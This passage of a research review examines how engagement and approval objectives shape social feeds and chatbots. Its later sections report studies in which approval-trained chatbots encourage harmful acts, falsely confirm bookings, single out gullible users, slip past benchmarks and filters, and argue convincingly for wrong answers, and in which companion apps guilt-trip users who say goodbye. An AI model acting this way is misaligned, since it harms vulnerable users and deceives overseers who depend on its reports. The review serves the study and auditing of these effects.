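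The last two rows of the table help explain why users might engage with content they don't want. Twitter's internal A/B tests showed that people spent more time on the platform when they had the engagement feed. Yet Milli's participants were less keen to see the political tweets it picked than those in the chronological feed. If the algorithm had been finding what people would choose on reflection, participants should have liked the political tweets it picked at least as much as the chronological ones.

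Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of the same 20 or so. This feed contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement feed. It also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them, so a larger pool might have produced a less one-sided result. Still, what people say they want is not a measure of fairness, and the researchers did not check whether any of the tweets were true.

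### What else changes with the feed

An engagement feed differs from a chronological one in more than its engagement objective. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Milli's data by account. In a balanced sample of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants, Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 engagement feeds. The ranking also made right-leaning accounts more visible, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk replied to or retweeted it, its verification status and its posting style.

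This fits the idea that engagement ranking rewarded provocation whatever its source, and that right-leaning accounts gained because they provoked more. But attention from the platform's owner could also explain the pattern, and both could be at work. Efstratiou and colleagues present their work as a description of what users saw, not a strict test of cause.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected up to 100 posts from each participant's algorithmic feed and up to 100 from their chronological feed in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Some of that gap probably arises because the chronological feed shows posts before they have had time to collect likes. The algorithmic feed also contained 27% more posts from political activists, 22% more from entertainment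 accounts and 58% fewer from news organisations. An auditor who looked only for outrage would miss that the system also promoted entertainment.

The algorithm also affects the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Gauthier and colleagues measured this by randomly moving some users of the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks. Afterwards, the chronological feeds of those who had moved contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed. Comparing the two feeds can therefore understate the algorithm's influence, because the chronological feed already reflects part of it.

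### Switching the ranking off

A ranking algorithm's effect on a feed has to be measured separately from its effect on the people who read it. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that the default ranking was more engaging, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

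Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed less uncivil content on Facebook, as critics of engagement ranking would expect, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Facebook's ranking rewarded engagement but also penalized posts the company judged harmful. A chronological feed does neither, so using one to remove an engagement objective can make a feed less accurate. Facebook had also stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking that September, so the ranking that Guess and colleagues switched off was probably milder than the one used in 2018, which may have reduced the difference between the two feeds.

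Gauthier and colleagues offer another reason for the null result. People in their experiment who had found activist accounts through the algorithm kept following them after it was switched off, so they still saw much of the same political content. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Among the much larger group who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed neither significantly. However, the two groups had originally chosen different feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Neither switch affected how warmly people felt toward the two parties.

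Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension changed the ranking only of political posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic conduct, and left the rest of the algorithm running. After three days without any changes, one treatment group saw 91% less of this material for a week and another saw 23% more, each compared with its own control group.

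People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about five points in the first group and rose by about five in the second. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. The results show that hostile posts affect readers, but the researchers, not an engagement objective, decided how many hostile posts people saw.

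Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how much people used X, liked posts or reshared them. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts drew more than non-political ones. This conflicts with a simple reading of Rathje's results. One possible explanation is that X's ranking had already chosen the posts, so the milder ones in the feed were probably engaging for some other reason. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. People who saw more hostile material reshared 1.07% of posts, against 0.52% in their control group, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

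Findings conflict on whether engagement falls when a platform shows less harmful content. Users' activity did not fall when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. But Rathje and colleagues cite press reports of another Facebook test, in which engagement fell after the company demoted posts that users had rated "bad for the world". Facebook did not adopt that change.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also create accounts that follow fixed rules and record what the system recommends to them. These accounts have no preferences of their own, so any difference in what two of them are recommended must come from their instructions, the platform or chance. But what they see depends heavily on how they start. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes Twitter accounts that behaved identically except for the first account they followed, which strongly influenced the politics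 of their feeds.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argue that an ordinary bot audit cannot show that a recommender caused anything. If a bot follows YouTube's recommendations to extreme videos, a real person with the same history might have found even more extreme ones by searching, in which case the recommender had a moderating effect.

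They therefore used the viewing histories of real people. For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three picked from YouTube's recommendations instead. One took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

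The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bots that copied a real person's viewing. The gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of far-right content. When other bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. YouTube's recommender was evidently not the main reason people watched extreme videos in 2021 and 2022, though it had changed substantially in 2019 and may have behaved differently before then. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored the partisanship of channels, not the anger in the videos, so the recommender could have favoured the angriest moderate channels without their study detecting it.

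In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked whether engagement could explain what a platform recommended. In 323 week-long runs, new accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, or none, and then received more than 280,000 recommendations in total. Both Democratic and Republican accounts saw more attacks on the opposing party than praise of their own. Democratic accounts received videos attacking their own party at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

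The team then built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended based only on visible measures such as likes, comments and views. The real recommendations leaned further toward the Republicans than these models predicted. Engagement may still explain the gap, because platforms hold data that outsiders cannot see. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long each user would watch a video. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated how strong an unseen signal would need to be to explain the gap, but they could not identify the mechanism.

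### From ranking posts to writing replies

A ranker can only promote what people have already posted, so it can't promote angry posts about a new bus timetable if nobody has written any. A generative model can write an angry answer to any question, so its training could in principle add outrage that no person had expressed.

Social media also gives people a motive for outrage that a private chat lacks. Rathje and colleagues suggest that users share attacks on the other side partly to show loyalty to their own side. A thumbs-up in a chatbot has no such audience. The user who clicks it may enjoy praise, or anger on their behalf, but is unlikely to reward anger directed at them. The findings about outrage in feeds are therefore a poor guide to how much outrage a chatbot will produce. They are more relevant to models trained to write engaging posts, which do have an audience.

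A chatbot tuned on user reactions is more like the people in Brady's experiments than like Twitter's ranker, because it changes what it writes according to what earned approval. Those participants learned to share neutral posts as readily as outraged ones when the neutral posts earned the likes. So to predict how a chatbot will change, an auditor needs to know what its users reward.

For a chatbot, the baseline would be the same model trained without the engagement signal, like the version Han and colleagues trained with zero weight on predicted hearts. Usually only the developer can produce one. An outsider could compare the chatbot with an earlier release or a public base policy, but these differ from it in many ways besides the engagement signal, just as a chronological feed differs from an engagement-ranked one in more than its objective.

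Best-of-N selection by predicted engagement is a closer match because it is also a form of ranking. If the developer saved the rejected answers, an auditor could pick one at random for each prompt and compare these with the answers the system kept. The random picks would serve as the baseline, as the chronological feed does, and would come from the same model on the same day.

The baseline may still contain some of the effect, as it did on X. For example, if an auditor compared one of the models behind Meta's AI characters before and after reinforcement learning, both versions would already have learned from examples selected partly by predicted engagement.

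An auditor could adapt Milli's survey question by showing people several answers to their own question, in random order, and asking which kind they would like to receive in future. If users kept chatting after answers they said they didn't want, this would be evidence of the same gap between behaviour and stated wishes that Milli found for political tweets. The auditor would also have to score the answers for accuracy, because someone who wants to hear that 0.999… is less than 1 may choose that answer in a survey as well as give it a thumbs-up.

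Hosseinmardi's method, which simulates users with fixed behaviour, is harder to adapt to chatbots. A bot can watch the next video in a person's history regardless of what YouTube recommends, but each message in a conversation responds to the one before it. If the chatbot gives a different answer from the one in the original log, the person's next recorded message may no longer make sense.

An auditor could instead give two simulated users the same opening questions but different rules for continuing. One would accept every offer or follow-up question at the end of a reply, and the other would stop once it had its answer. Comparing the length and emotional intensity of their conversations would show how much the chatbot's invitations affect both, but not why the chatbot makes them.

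Building up a history is also less important when testing a chatbot. The YouTube and TikTok bots needed a viewing history because those platforms choose videos separately for each account. Training on users' reactions normally changes one set of weights that everyone shares, so a new account should show most of the effect from its first message. A history would matter mainly for chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

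## What users reward and what keeps them talking

An auditor who suspects an engagement objective needs to predict which output features it would make more common. By the covariance argument, these are the features that go with more clicks, longer chats or more return visits among the answers a model already gives. For chatbots, the evidence suggests these are affection, praise and striking phrasing more than outrage. Most of this evidence is correlational, though, and people also keep talking to a chatbot because it helps them.

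### Affection and long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so these are extreme cases.

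After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot expressing romantic interest, claiming to be sentient, or telling the user that an idea had historic importance. An LLM judge read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fit on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 counted as a match. On average across participants, 65% of the chatbot's messages praised or encouraged the user, 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 21% claimed or implied sentience.

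The judge labeled too many messages as matches. In a test sample of 560 messages, it found 299 matches, but a majority of human annotators confirmed only 183 of them. Among individual codes, annotators confirmed 11 of 12 matches for romantic interest from the chatbot but only 4 of 13 for grand significance, so the labels behind the romance findings are much more reliable.

To relate the codes to engagement, Moore and colleagues counted how many messages remained in the conversation after each message. For each code they fitted

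log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × position + error,

where "code" is 1 if the message matches and 0 if it doesn't, and "position" is the fraction of the conversation already over. The ratio e^β₁ compares the number of messages remaining with and without the code, so a β₁ of 0.7 would mean about twice as many. For romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the ratio was more than two. The chatbot's claims of sentience, false claims about its abilities and talk of grand significance also went with longer conversations.

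The regression cannot establish that romance keeps people talking. With position held fixed, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. At the halfway point, for example, 500 messages remain in a conversation of 1,000 and 10 remain in a conversation of 20. The estimate therefore mostly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations, and it would look much the same if the romance had developed only because the conversation was already long.

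Differences between people could also produce the pattern. A lonely user might both flirt with a chatbot and talk to it for hours, and the regression did not compare each user's romantic conversations with that user's other conversations. One participant supplied 31% of the messages. Users also often expressed romantic interest first. After they did, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for research on causes.

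An experiment that randomly exposed vulnerable people to a chatbot's declarations of love would be hard to justify, but the randomness in chatbots' answers may offer another way to test whether affection keeps users talking. Given the same conversation, a model will sometimes reply affectionately and sometimes not. An auditor with the logs and the original model could estimate how likely an affectionate reply was at each point, then compare users who got one with users who had the same chance but didn't. If the first group talked for longer, something about the affectionate replies was probably responsible, though it might be their length or the questions they contained rather than the affection.

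### Replies to goodbyes

We know what users want when they say goodbye, which is seldom true in the middle of a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp, 2025) examines how apps that offer an artificial friend or partner, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, respond to goodbyes. A GPT model played the user, opening with a question or a casual remark, chatting naturally and eventually saying goodbye. Researchers then read the apps' replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, including implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot and pressing the user for an answer with more questions.

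About 40% of the 1,200 farewells the researchers examined drew a manipulative reply. The audit used simulated users, which cannot feel guilty or curious, so it shows what the apps write but not whether it keeps people talking. To test that, the researchers ran experiments in which chatbots used the same tactics on 3,300 US adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because most people stop soon after saying goodbye, so the baseline is low.

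Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. People who received these replies also felt more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app. The same tactic can therefore look good or bad depending on the behavioural metric. Nie and colleagues ranked answers partly by whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. An annoyed response to a guilt-tripping farewell would count as a success by that measure, though the farewell might count as a failure if the measure were whether the user was still active a month later.

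If a developer rewarded responses that users replied to immediately, an auditor should expect the tuned model to resist goodbyes more than its base policy does. Resistance without that comparison is weaker evidence, because it could also come from a companion app's hidden instructions or from romantic fiction in the pretraining data.

### What readers upvote

People might reward different features in ordinary answers to questions. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Answers to popular questions get more votes, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. For 900 of the questions, they took one real answer at each level and asked four language models to write answers aimed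 at the same levels.

An LLM judge scored every answer on three traits: logic (claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readability, rhetorical devices and memorable phrases). On a sample of 100 questions, the judge's scores correlated at 0.87 or higher with those of human annotators.

The table gives the correlation between each trait and engagement level, with answers from the model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the comparison. A correlation of 1 means higher levels always went with higher scores, and 0 means no relationship.

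| Trait | Real answers, subjective questions | Real answers, objective questions | Model's answers, subjective questions | Model's answers, objective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Affect | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Expression | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

When asked for a more engaging answer, the model added explicit reasoning, which real readers did not reward. It also added emotion and expressive phrasing, which was the right direction, but it greatly exaggerated both. Among the real answers, expressive phrasing had the clearest relationship with votes, while emotion had only a slight one. The emotion score combines anger, admiration, nostalgia and other feelings, so the result doesn't show that outrage in particular earns votes.

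These figures are also associations. A well-known author may write more vividly and also attract votes by reputation, and early answers have more time to collect votes. Like retweets, upvotes come from an audience of strangers, so the figures are a better guide to models trained to write popular posts than to chatbots.

Auditors should be careful about using an LLM to judge which answers are engaging. Zhang and colleagues had four models rank the real answers to each question. Three did no better than chance on average, and the best reached a correlation of only 0.18 with the real order. A simple predictor trained on the scores for the three traits reached 0.36. When the team trained such a predictor on the models' own answers, it ranked those almost perfectly (0.95) but failed on real ones (−0.07). An audit built entirely on synthetic examples of "engaging" text could therefore look very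 reliable without measuring what makes real answers engaging.

People's choices also depended on how the researchers asked. When 100 annotators compared a model's answer with a real one and chose which they would rather like or endorse, the model's answer won 60.4% of 134 comparisons. Readers on the platforms had shown no preference for explicit reasoning, but the annotators often chose answers with a lot of it. The models' answers differed from the real ones in many other ways, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But they suggest that a reward learned from annotators could favour thorough, orderly answers, while one learned from votes could favour vivid ones.

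Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the models' answers to remove reasoning they considered excessive. The rewritten versions won 67.4% of comparisons with real answers, but the margin of error was too wide to establish an improvement on 60.4%. Three LLM judges from other model families compared the rewritten answers with the originals and found unsupported additions in an average of 7.3%. Making an answer more appealing can introduce errors even when the instructions require factual consistency.

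### Whether users notice

Thumbs-down clicks might correct a model's flattery and hooks if users recognised and disliked them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether users recognise such tactics by interviewing 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 scenarios, each pairing a manipulative reply with a neutral one to the same request. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

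Participants easily noticed blatant cases. Of the 34, 31 recognised simulated intimacy and 31 recognised unrequested product recommendations. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery, and 19 recognised needless length or follow-up questions, which the researchers call interaction padding. Those who missed these subtler tactics often mistook them for ordinary politeness or help. Participants who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were not consistently better at spotting manipulation.

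Users probably recognize manipulation less often in everyday use, where nobody gives them a neutral reply for comparison or asks about manipulation. The high figure for intimacy also comes from an extreme scenario, in which a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. We can infer little from it about whether users would object to a chatbot that says it missed them.

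Some participants who recognised that a reply was manipulative still accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. In one scenario, the chatbot congratulated a user for stopping their medication, and a participant called the reply "heart-warming". An engagement signal could therefore reward some manipulative tactics that people recognise, as well as those they overlook.

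Users who already suspect sycophancy have better ways to detect it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users presented business ideas they knew were bad to see whether the chatbot would object. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or asked it again with the opposite slant. Many learned to recognise stock praise at the start of an answer and "Would you like me to..." at the end.

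These checks can reveal sycophancy, but the users could only guess at its cause. Some blamed RLHF, and others blamed a business decision to keep people engaged. One quoted what they said was a hidden instruction for GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe" and tone. Such an instruction would make the model more agreeable without any engagement reward. Users' memories of model versions are also unreliable evidence. One recalled an April release of GPT-4o as objective and said the flattery began after May. If the user meant 2025, this seems to conflict with OpenAI's withdrawal of an April update for being too flattering.

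### When people return because it helps

Enjoyment and continued use may reflect a real benefit, and some of the same evidence supports this. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.96% of the Reddit discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed negative ones. These figures are rough because they come from counting emotional words, so a complaint that quotes the chatbot's "Beautiful" or "Perfect" could count as positive. The individual accounts are harder to dismiss, since some users said that validation helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

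*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. The research combined interviews, focus groups and a four-week diary study over six months, though only some participants took part in every stage. Participants valued being able to talk to a chatbot at any hour, without judgement and at little cost. Several had given up therapy because they could not afford it. They also worried about dependence, privacy and hearing only their own side of an argument, but many kept using chatbots because they had no better option.

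Vecchione and colleagues describe the chatbots as optimised for engagement, but interviews with users cannot establish what the developers rewarded. The study is more useful for showing why return visits are hard to interpret. Kleinberg's model of the impulsive and reflective user helps explain this difficulty because it includes W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With the earlier values of *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5, a user whose alternative is worth 1 gains nothing from visiting once moreishness, *p*, reaches 0.8. If the alternative is worth only 0.25, perhaps because the user has no therapist and no friend to call, the same visit still has a net benefit of 4.5. This user will keep returning, and is right to, even though the chatbot wastes much of their time.

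Satisfaction surveys can catch cases like the unwanted farewells, where people stay without enjoying it, but not cases where people enjoy being misled. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people trusted sycophantic answers more. To tell whether a feature benefits users or only keeps them talking, an auditor therefore needs to run an experiment that changes one feature at a time and measure an outcome that does not depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot.

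Suppose a developer removes closing offers such as "Want me to explain further?" for a random half of the people who ask for help with code. Users without the offers send 8 messages on average, while the others send 11. If both groups fix their bugs equally often and can explain the fix equally well a week later, the three extra messages had no benefit that an auditor could measure. If the group without the offers fixes fewer bugs, the offers were useful and the longer conversations reflected that. An auditor could study praise the same way, by randomly assigning people to a validating or a challenging tutor, asking how much they enjoyed it, and then testing what they had learned.

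Emotional support has no outcome as easy to check as a fixed bug, so the auditor would have to follow people for longer and measure outcomes such as symptoms, sleep and contact with friends. Offering free counselling to a randomly chosen group of users would also help. If that group then used the chatbot much less than the others, many of their earlier visits were probably due to a lack of alternatives.

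## Experiments that train models on approval or engagement

Researchers who train a model know what they rewarded and can compare the result with the model they started from, which outside auditors can rarely do. Several teams have trained models on approval or engagement in this way. Some of the models began to encourage harmful behaviour, invent facts or use more populist language, and public benchmarks often missed the change. Most of the experiments used small models and simulated users, so they are better evidence that this training can have such effects than of how often it does in products.

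### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They used language models to play the users because collecting new clicks from real people after every round would have been expensive, and ethically doubtful for conversations about drugs or violence. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

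In each round, the chatbot replied to a new batch of simulated users, and a second model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team trained the chatbot on these conversations with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method similar to DPO that uses separate good and bad examples instead of pairs of answers to the same prompt. The retrained chatbot then produced the conversations for the next round.

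| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Tempted by drink, drugs, theft or violence | Encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the failure | Falsely confirm the booking, or talk the user out of it |
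| Advice | Undecided about a risky step, such as trying smoking | Having taken the risk, which simulated users then enjoyed | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

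The team chose the reward and compared each model with its starting point, so there is little doubt that the ratings caused the change. It is less certain that real people would give such ratings. In three of the four settings, the rater was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the chatbot started from. The booking tool failed every time, and risky choices reliably turned out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues concede that these details are unrealistic, but argue that a few real users with similar tastes would be enough to cause harm. This argument holds only if a model can learn to identify those users and treat them differently.

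### Finding the few users who reward harm

To test this, the team changed the therapy setting so that only a minority of users, as few as 2%, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Each conversation came with a short profile of the user, as though the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The profiles of these susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions. After training, the chatbot encouraged the susceptible users' harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

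Such a small minority is enough because the chatbot can treat its members differently. Suppose encouragement raises the ratings of the 2% of users who are susceptible by four points and lowers everyone else's by four. Encouraging everyone would then lower the average rating by 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 4 = 3.84 points. But a chatbot that can identify the susceptible users can encourage only them, gaining four points in each of those conversations and losing nothing in the others. The covariance result applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the user's profile, so sensible feedback from 98% of users does not protect the other 2%.

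The chatbot could also learn to target susceptible users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one follow-up, susceptible users' profiles mentioned red objects and the others' mentioned blue ones. The chatbot learned to tell the groups apart by colour faster than it had learned to do so by gullibility. In another, both kinds of user began identically, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. These follow-ups used an even mix of the two groups, so they don't show how well the chatbot would identify susceptible users from such clues when they are only 2% of users.

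An auditor who averages over many users could easily miss this kind of targeting. Asking the same question under different user profiles would be a better test, but the auditor might not think to vary the trait the model responds to, such as the user's favourite colour. Real conversation logs would help, because they contain the clues that a deployed model could have learned from.

### What the benchmarks missed

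Williams and colleagues also tested their trained models on three public benchmarks. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the prompt hints at what the user believes. The second tests whether a model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third measures how often a model's completions of unfinished sentences are toxic.

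Benchmark scores often did not change, even for models trained only on users who rewarded harm. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. An auditor who relied on these benchmarks would have approved a chatbot that encouraged some of its users to take drugs.

The harmful behaviour sometimes carried over to new tasks. The model trained in the advice setting also consistently gave false confirmations in the booking setting, where it had received no training. The benchmarks probably failed to detect the change because their questions were so unlike the training conversations.

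The team then tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into every round of training. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce harmful replies, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. The safety data did improve benchmark scores, and some models scored as safer than before any training on feedback. A developer who took this precaution could therefore get reassuring test results while vulnerable users still received dangerous advice.

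Another precaution was to have GPT-4o-mini discard conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it shifted the chatbot's deception from giving false confirmations to discouraging users from booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel. The filter often failed to recognise this as harmful.

LLM judges can still help if they are given conversations like those used in training. With such conversations, GPT-4o-mini could recognise the blatant therapy and politics replies. Outsiders seldom have them, so an auditor should ask the developer for a sample. Detection also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. GPT-4o-mini did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it had information that the user was gullible.

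Reading the model's reasoning would not have resolved the question either. When the team had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### More convincing but no more correct

Rewarding approval can also favour wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a model of similar size to write programs. They used two reward models for the question-answering model, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for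 each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

The team also did a separate comparison using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators accepted 47% of the wrong answers before training and 70% after. With the other question-answering reward, acceptance rose from 41% to 65%, and for programs it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test that the evaluators wrote.

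When the team rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

However, a flaw in the question-answering setup may explain much of the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding persuasive, not for being correct.

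Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena reward with complete passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains why the model learned so little. The newer model or the reasoning also mattered, because accuracy fell during training when they reran the original setup but not when they shortened the passages and kept these two changes.

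They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain in the other two settings. In the programming setting, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which weakens that result but does not overturn it. Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, so the study still shows that rewarding approval can lead people to accept more wrong answers when a model has no way to find the right ones. Users also ask chatbots about things the chatbots cannot know, so an auditor should include such questions when comparing a tuned model with its base policy.

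The critique also affects Williams and colleagues' argument, because they cited Wen's study as evidence that their simulated results would hold for real people. Micah Carroll co-led the Williams study and co-wrote the critique. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Developers' records are more direct evidence of this than either experiment. The finding that a model can target a 2% minority still comes from experiments with simulated users.

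It is also unclear how these results would change with the much more capable models of 2026. A better model can gain approval by being right more often, as the corrected experiment suggests, but it may also be better at identifying which users want flattery. The experiments do not cover long relationships with a chatbot either. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two turns.

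### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write text that wins over an audience rather than a single chatbot user. Given a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, a model wrote two competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, respectively. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 different characters, each of whom gave a purchase, vote or like to one of the two versions. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

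El and Zou used two training methods. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trained a model on the version that most of the audience had chosen, together with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments on both versions, which might help it learn what had worked in a message. Text feedback usually produced the more successful messages. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons.

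GPT-4o then checked messages based on 1,024 new items per task, answering a yes-or-no question about each type of harm. The table gives the share of messages flagged before training and after text feedback. Its last two columns give the average relative change across both models and both training methods, one for the 20 characters and the other for an alternative audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

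| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama | Average change, characters | Average change, alternative audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +25.4% | 0.0% |
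| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% | +71.1% | +9.2% |

In their abstract, El and Zou highlight a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure comes from one combination of model and method, Qwen with text feedback, where flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57. The average change of 71.1% is also misleading because it gives great weight to Qwen's large relative rise from a very low starting point. Averaged across both models and methods, the share of posts flagged as disinformation rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, a relative increase of about 11%.

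The abstract also combines results from different models. The 4.9-point gain in vote share comes from Llama, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen.

"Disinformation" here means only numbers that GPT-4o flagged as absent from the source. One flagged post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, while the source article gave it as at least 78. This definition excludes false claims without numbers and includes correct figures from other sources.

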